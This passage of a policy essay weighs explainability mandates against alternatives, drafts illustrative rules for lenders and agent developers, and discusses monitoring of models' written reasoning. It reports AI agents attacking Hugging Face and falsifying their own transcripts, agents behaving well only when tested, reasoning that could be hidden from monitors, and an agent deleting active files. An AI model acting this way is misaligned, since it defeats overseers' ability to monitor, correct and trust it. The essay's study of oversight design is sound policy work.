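Konrad and colleagues offer the most developed alternative to a mandate. What they call the open-box fallacy is to make knowledge of a model's internals the condition for using it. They would have authorities approve a particular use after checking six components, shown here with invented examples for a loan model:

| Component | Question | A loan model that might pass |
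|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the approved use? | The bank uses it for personal loans and not for mortgages |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | Analysts compare predicted and actual repayment |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures after release? | Staff review error rates every month |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The bank answers for every decision |
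| Contestability | Can people obtain reasons and appeal? | Applicants get reasons and can reach a reviewer |
| Revocation readiness | Has someone decided in advance when to stop? | Use ends if defaults exceed the forecast by a fifth |

Each component gets a 1 if it is present and well documented and a 0 if it isn't. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

result = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

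A bank with an excellent model but no appeals process therefore scores 0, and it can't make up for this with higher accuracy. If a use scores 1, the authorities may consider it but don't have to approve it.

Approval applies to a particular use of a model because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. But on one task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who did not.

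The minimum rule is stricter than it first appears. Konrad and colleagues rate how well existing American and European rules cover the six components in five areas, and they find at least one component thin in every area. Monitoring is thin in medicine and credit, the power to withdraw a tool is thin in hiring, and the right of affected people to appeal is thin for self-driving vehicles and critical infrastructure. Criminal justice is thin on four of the six. If thin counted as absent, a system that met only the existing rules would fail in all five areas. A company could do more than the rules require, but how much the scheme would stop matters to anyone who supports it as a lighter alternative to explainability.

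It also requires some explanation, since people can't contest a decision without reasons. Konrad and colleagues want much the same thing for the loan applicant as supporters of a right to explanation do. They point to counterfactuals and refusal notices as proof that an opaque model can provide such an explanation. That is too optimistic, because counterfactuals do little to help someone show that a refusal was wrong. Comparing predicted and actual repayment is also an incomplete check, since it leaves out everyone the bank refused.

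The paper's case against relying on a model's internals is weaker than it looks in one respect, because it repeatedly cites the misleading 53-point gap from the study of patient cases. The failed attempts to correct the model would be better evidence. The paper also concedes that examining internals may be the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Such evidence could be decisive for an agent that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it.

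The Hugging Face break-in shows that monitoring is promising but depends on models' reasoning being readable. Henry reports that, according to OpenAI, the monitoring of written reasoning it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in, but it wasn't running at the time. This supports requiring such monitoring. But OpenAI's claim is hypothetical, and the agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), such monitoring may not be a particularly effective defense, and future agents may not reason in ordinary language. A regulator who requires monitoring instead of explanation may still have to make sure that models' reasoning stays readable.

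### Secrets and security

The US Chamber of Commerce's worry about competitors and fraudsters applies to explanations in general. Researchers have copied models using only their inputs and outputs, and an applicant who knows the formula can adjust her application to suit it. But in 2022 Mohammadi and colleagues knew of no research showing that explanations had led to theft, copying or attacks in practice. This is only modestly reassuring, because few companies then offered explanations detailed enough to be worth stealing.

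The risk of explaining a model depends on who receives the explanation. An applicant needs to know about her missed payment, but she doesn't need to see the weights for every other customer. An auditor may need the weights and can keep them confidential. For AI agents, publishing exactly what a monitor flags could help people evade it, so only the people who have to check the monitor should get those details.

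Confidential review works less well when the government itself uses the model in secret. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes how classification already makes it hard to confirm that the American executive obeys the law, and how AI adds a second layer of opacity. Courts largely defer to the executive on national security, and Congress has few staff and limited expertise, so the judges and legislators who most need to examine these systems are poorly placed to do so. A mandate that exempted all national security systems would not solve this problem.

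### Facts, values and different recipients

Some of these disputes are about facts, and research could settle them, at least for a particular use. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do readable models lose accuracy? | Facts | Comparing the best models of each kind on the same task |
| Do explanations help reviewers catch errors? | Facts | Randomized tests that include wrong outputs |
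| Do firms look for faults too little? | Facts | Comparing the faults they find with and without a legal duty |
| Would a mandate lead to safer designs? | Facts, but about the future | Watching what developers build after a limited rule |
| Does a bank owe people reasons that don't reduce errors? | Values | A political decision |
| How much accuracy is understanding worth? | Values, once the loss is known | A political decision |
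| Should models meet a higher standard than people? | Both | Evidence on how widely their errors spread, then a political decision |

The choice between a readable model and a more accurate opaque one depends on both facts and values. Suppose the readable model makes 600 errors in 10,000 decisions and the opaque one makes 500. If people can use the readable model's reasons to get more than 100 additional errors corrected, it leaves fewer errors overall, provided the appeals create few new ones. If they get only 40 more corrected, the legislator has to decide whether letting everyone know the rule that applies to them is worth 60 extra errors. People may reasonably answer differently for loans and for cancer screening.

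Other disputes disappear once both sides say who should receive the explanation and what for. The claim that explanations are impossible is true if a regulator wants a complete account of a language model, but not if an applicant wants the principal reasons for a lender's scorecard decision. The claim that explanations don't improve oversight fits many experiments in which people reviewed single outputs, but not the case of the doctors who read a whole model and found its dangerous rule. The objection that surgeons don't explain their brains concerns a different kind of explanation from the one a patient wants when she asks why her surgeon recommends an operation.

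The hardest cases are those where it is clear who needs an explanation and why, but nobody can supply one. A refused loan applicant may be entitled to the true reasons for a language model's recommendation even though no method can reliably find them. The bank can switch to a readable model, and the law should require it to show a substantial benefit before using one that isn't readable. An engineer who supervises a software agent has no readable model to switch to. For agents, a duty to limit their permissions, monitor them and keep their reasoning as readable as possible has more support than a duty to explain everything they do.

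## Writing a requirement and checking that it is met

A refused loan applicant and an engineer who supervises a software agent need different rules, but the drafters of both must decide who gets the explanation, what that person should be able to do with it, which systems the rule covers, and whether to prescribe a method or a result. They must also decide what evidence firms file, who may inspect the model, and what happens when nobody can explain it.

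### Recipient, purpose and coverage

In *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) advise drafters to settle the purpose, audience and risk before choosing the type of explanation and its level of detail. Sovrano and colleagues sorted the AI Act's duties by who receives the explanation, whether it covers one output or the whole system, and whether it comes before or after use. If a draft leaves any of these open, the firm can choose. For example, a lender could satisfy "users must receive an explanation" by giving its own loan officers a leaflet on credit scoring.

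A requirement is easier to check if it states its purpose as something the recipient can do after getting the explanation. For example, an applicant should be able to find a wrong entry in her file, and an engineer should be able to stop an agent before its next harmful action. An inspector can test both by planting an error and counting how many people find it, but testing whether someone "understands the system" is much harder.

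Drafters can define which systems a rule covers by their technology or by their effects on people. If a rule covered only neural networks, lenders could switch to models that combine hundreds of decision trees, which are just as hard to read. It is safer to cover every decision of a certain kind, as American credit law does.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tiers for agents, based on the consequences of failure. The top tier includes health care and critical infrastructure, the second includes software deployment and financial accounts, and the third includes scheduling. But an agent can change tiers without any change to its model. A scheduling assistant with access to the company's bank account can do serious financial harm, so the duties should depend on the agent's permissions.

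### Methods, results and proof

It is easy to check compliance with a law that requires a particular method. If the law required SHAP, an inspector would only have to confirm that a lender runs it, so a lender could pass even if it had picked a baseline that hides awkward reasons. A law that requires a result leaves firms free to adopt better methods, but someone has to measure the result.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a middle course. Its version of Article 13 of the AI Act, reproduced by Witzel and colleagues, would have required providers to use every available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable. The final article doesn't contain this duty. The duty would have kept pace with research, but a provider could have run a dozen explanation methods and got conflicting answers.

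*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers report five things about how well overseers can monitor a model's reasoning. It lets developers choose the tests, partly because they could optimize for a fixed one, but this makes it harder for outsiders to compare the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report how much the reasoning text helps a monitor, but they use different tasks and measures. A regulator could add a small common test, with new cases every year, and let each firm register its own tests in advance.

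Firms should break down the figures they file by type of decision. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud-detection system that was right more than 98% of the time. On the day of an audit, 23% of its decisions lacked an explanation that met the required standard. The share was 62% for transactions above $10,000, which implies about 7% for the rest.

Pathak's score also shows why regulators should ask for the underlying data. It treats agreement between SHAP and LIME as a sign of quality, although the two can disagree and both be right. The reported trend is also inconsistent with the result, since a rise of 0.8 percentage points a week adds up to about 42 points over a year, but the share reached only 23%.

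### Inspection and fallbacks

A lender's inspector needs to run altered applications through the model but doesn't need to see its code. An agent's inspector needs the agent's unedited reasoning text. Developers have good reasons to guard this text, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. Several developers have already given METR the raw reasoning of internal models, for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026. The regulator should appoint the inspector, because a firm that can replace its inspector after a bad report will probably get more favorable reports.

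If nobody can adequately explain a model, the law can ban that use of it, limit the use more tightly or require other safeguards. Banning an opaque credit model does little harm if a readable one works well enough. For agents doing risky tasks, a regulator could take a less drastic step and require a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model can match the larger one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power.

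Delaney and colleagues call the overall burden on developers of keeping models monitorable the "monitorability tax". A voluntary agreement between companies may be enough if the tax is small, but a large tax gives each company a strong reason to break the agreement. Lawmakers should write their chosen fallback into the rule, because otherwise a regulator who finds a popular product unexplainable may have to choose between banning it and doing nothing.

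### Six designs and how firms could comply on paper

A right to reasons gives the person affected by a decision information they can use. But a firm can technically comply by giving reasons that apply to almost everyone, such as "insufficient credit history". The rule should therefore require reasons that evidence could refute, along with the data behind them.

Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin proposed a stricter rule in 2019, that people should use a black-box model for a high-stakes decision only if no readable model can match its accuracy. The rule is appealing because it never requires anyone to give up accuracy, but it depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a lender's black-box model makes 100 errors on 2,000 test cases and a readable one makes 110. If the readable model gets 25 of the black-box model's errors right, and the black-box model gets 35 of the readable model's errors right,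 the difference of half a percentage point has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.3 points, so we can't tell from this test which model is better. The lender must then use the readable model if it has to prove that its black-box model is more accurate, but it can keep the black-box model if the regulator has to prove that the two are equal.

A lender that prefers its opaque model could also build a poor readable model for the comparison. To prevent this, the regulator could give the lender's data to an independent team and let the team try to build a readable model that matches the opaque one.

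Witzel and colleagues go further and want policymakers to call explicitly for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. They suggest considering mandatory standards and audits for high-impact uses, and propose "no-go" zones where post hoc explanations would not be acceptable. Developers would then know before they built a model whether they could rely on SHAP or LIME. But a zone as broad as "health care" would cover X-rays as well as tables of test results, and interpretable models are less suitable for X-rays.

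Witzel and colleagues say it is now always possible to build an interpretable model. Their evidence is a technique from their employer, PolyML, that picks a few inputs, typically three to seven, before anyone builds the model. Using few inputs makes a model easier to examine, but knowing which five inputs a neural network uses doesn't reveal how it combines them. A firm could nominally comply by calling such a network interpretable, or by using a formula with 100 terms, which Witzel and colleagues themselves consider impossible to grasp. A workable requirement would need a limit on size and a test of whether people can predict what the model will do.

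The most direct rule would require a firm to prove, in a test, that its overseers perform better with explanations than without them. But the firm could choose its best overseers for the test, give them plenty of time, and include only errors that its explanations expose. The regulator should therefore choose the cases, overseers and deadlines.

Agents' records and readable reasoning help people stop an agent or investigate afterward, and most of today's systems can provide them. In one failure that Syed and colleagues list, an agent deletes active files because their names match "old". The engineer would need the instruction, the list of files and the agent's reasoning to find that mistake. A firm can technically comply by storing logs that nobody reads, or summaries that omit the reasoning. Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems may store their memories as numbers instead of text,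 so a complete record could still be unreadable. The logs must also be kept where the agent can't edit them, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs.

Lawmakers could also require developers to publish their interpretability findings before release. Outsiders would then learn about problems that behavioral tests miss, such as a model recognizing that it is being tested without saying so. But a developer that searched less thoroughly would have less to publish, so the law should specify which questions to investigate. It should also require developers to report searches that found nothing, including how often the same method finds problems planted by others. Publishing the findings wouldn't by itself prevent a release. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman think this suggests that reputational pressure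 may not be enough.

### An illustrative rule for a lender

The following text is an invented illustration, and so are its thresholds.

> 1. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant a notice stating which two factors counted most against her, what data it used for each, and one realistic change that would have led to approval.
> 2. The lender must file its explanation method and baseline before it uses the model. Each year, it must recompute the two factors for 1,000 refusals using a second baseline, which the regulator takes from a real group of applicants. The two factors may change in at most 5% of cases.
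> 3. For the same refusals, the lender must set each factor in turn to its filed baseline value and rerun the model. No factor omitted from the notice may raise the score more than a factor the notice cites.
> 4. Every two years, an independent tester must check whether people who receive these notices find errors in their files more often than people who receive only a general list of factors.
> 5. A lender that fails any of these checks must, until it passes, use a model that people can read.

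The invented loan model from earlier shows how clauses 2 and 3 would work. The applicant earned $34,000, had one missed payment and a debt ratio of 45%, and scored 533. The lender's notice cites the missed payment and the debt ratio. These factors have the two largest negative shares under both of the baselines used earlier, so she passes the stability check. If the rule required three factors, she would fail, because income counts against her under only one baseline. The result also depends on choosing a sensible baseline. If the second baseline had an income of $60,000, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 25%, income would have a share of −52 and become the main reason. The regulator must therefore use a real group as the baseline.

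For clause 3, the filed baseline is an income of $30,000, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 30%:

| Factor set to its baseline value | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 593 | +60 |
| Debt ratio | 568 | +35 |
| Income | 525 | −8 |

The notice passes. It would have failed if the lender had cited income instead of debt, because changing the omitted debt ratio raises the score by 35 points, while changing income lowers it by 8. These score changes don't match the SHAP shares of −50 and −25, because removing either problem also removes the whole 20-point penalty. The rule therefore checks which factors matter more, since requiring the amounts to match would fail a lender whose explanation was correct.

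Changing one factor at a time can miss important factors. Suppose another model takes 100 points off anyone who rents their home or lives in a certain district. If both apply to an applicant, changing either one leaves the deduction in place, so neither seems to matter. A lender whose explanation left both out could pass, while one that honestly cited them could fail. The check should therefore also change factors in pairs. A scoring model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, and testing them all takes little computing.

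Clause 4 tests usefulness. The tester could give volunteers an invented credit file in which one wrong entry caused the refusal, and count how many find that entry. If 40% find it with the general list and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 50%, the earlier calculation gives about 385 people per group. The test measures only whether people can find errors, so the regulator should also ask real applicants whether the suggested change was possible for them.

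The lender should also check each suggested change by entering it into the model before sending the notice, and keep the result. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals, only 1 out of 5 for stability, partly because its search starts at random. Two runs could give the same applicant different advice.

### An illustrative rule for a developer of agents

This second illustration is for developers of highly capable agents:

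> 1. The rule covers general-purpose models that can act as agents and are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models that the developer uses only internally.
> 2. Before wide use, the developer must tell the regulator whether training rewarded or penalized the reasoning text, whether training used text written by other models, how much computation the design lets the model do without writing anything down, and whether agents store memories or exchange messages in a form people can't read.
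> 3. The developer must report what share of harmful test actions its monitor misses, with and without the reasoning text, and the same figures for its previous model.
> 4. The regulator appoints an independent tester, who receives the unedited reasoning text, repeats the tests, adds new ones and may interview employees in confidence.
> 5. The agent needs human approval for any action that could do irreversible harm, unless the tests show that the monitor, with the reasoning text, misses fewer than 10% of harmful actions.

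The first clause follows Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which covers internal prototypes because a design that is hard to monitor is easier to abandon while it is still in development.

Clause 2 covers choices that affect monitorability, including several from research by Pachocki and colleagues. Davies and Bearman mostly leave such choices out of their disclosures, because outsiders often can't verify them and developers regard their training methods as secret. Redwood Research suggests that a tester could check claims about a model's design without revealing it by interviewing employees, who can also report false statements to the tester. This makes lying risky, but it won't reveal a change that nobody at the company has noticed. The measurements in clause 3 are meant to catch unintended changes, like the one OpenAI reported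 in Astra.

The rule requires developers to disclose training on the reasoning text. It doesn't ban such training because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the benefits may turn out to be worth making the model's reasoning somewhat harder to monitor.

The figures in clause 3 need careful reading, as three invented models show:

| | Missed, actions only | Missed, actions and reasoning | Benefit of the reasoning text |
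|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| New model A | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| New model B | 14% | 6% | 8 points |

The benefit of the reasoning text falls by the same amount for both new models. With model A, the text has become less informative, and the monitor misses more than twice as many harmful actions as before. With model B, the monitor has become better at judging actions, so it depends less on the text and misses fewer harmful actions. Clause 5 therefore limits the share of harmful actions that the monitor misses instead of setting a minimum benefit from the text. Model A would need human approval for its riskiest actions, but model B could pass.

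Whether model B passes depends on the size of the test. If the monitor misses 16 of 200 harmful actions, or 8%, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 5% and 13%. The rule should require the whole confidence interval to be below 10%, or a developer could pass by luck. Human approval is a weak safeguard if one engineer has to approve hundreds of actions a day, so the regulator should also limit that number.

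A developer could still choose harmful actions that are easy to detect, so the tester adds others. Redwood Research also recommends using instructions or extra training to try to get a model to hide its reasoning. Davies and Bearman suggest further tests of the written reasoning. In one, a grader scores from 0 to 4 how easily a person could follow it. Others check whether it mentions a planted hint that changed the answer, and whether the model does worse when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model does worse, the exact wording may have carried information that readers can't see.

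Clause 4 would require more than developers have promised. Google DeepMind says it may give outside evaluators raw reasoning text if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share model design details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that they could leak. A legal duty to provide access would need penalties for leaks as well as for refusals. The regulator would also need staff who can judge the results, and Delaney and colleagues advise governments to build that capacity before they adopt such rules.

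### Signs that a rule is failing

A regulator can look for signs that firms comply only on paper. Each of them can also have an innocent cause, so the regulator needs evidence to tell the two apart:

| Sign | Evidence to collect | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Most applicants receive identical notices | All notices from one quarter, and reruns of the model with the cited factors changed | Most refused applicants have the same problem |
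| Explanations never lead to a reversal | Every appeal, the time each reviewer spent, and fresh decisions by outside experts on a random sample | The appeals are weak |
| The firm picks its explanation method after it knows the result | Dated filings, logs of every method it ran, and reruns of the filed method on old cases | The firm repaired a faulty method |
| A developer's scores for readable reasoning rise while its monitor misses more | All test results for each version of the model, including unpublished ones | The newer tests are harder |
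| Nobody acts on agents' records | Access logs, and the time staff take to respond to a planted warning | Software blocks the actions first |

Suppose 70% of a lender's notices cite credit history and debt. If reruns show that these two factors mattered most in about 70% of refusals, the notices are repetitive but accurate. If they mattered most in only 30%, the lender is giving many people false reasons.

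When there are many appeals, an absence of reversals can be strong evidence that either few of the appealed decisions were wrong or the reviewers are missing errors. If 1% of the appealed decisions were wrong and reviewers caught every error, the chance of no reversals in 500 appeals would be about 0.7% (0.99^500). Outside experts can check whether reviewers are missing errors by deciding a few hundred of the rejected appeals again without seeing the lender's answer. If hardly anyone appeals, the regulator should draw the sample from all refusals instead, and ask applicants whether they understood the notice and knew that they could appeal.

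The regulator can check whether a lender chose its method after seeing the result by rerunning the filed method for 200 old notices. The reasons should match those in the notices, apart from small differences due to random sampling. If they often differ, and the notices tend to omit the same embarrassing factor, the lender has probably been choosing whichever method hides it. This check works only if the lender has kept the old version of the model and the data it used for each applicant, so the rule must require it to keep both for at least as long as an applicant can appeal.
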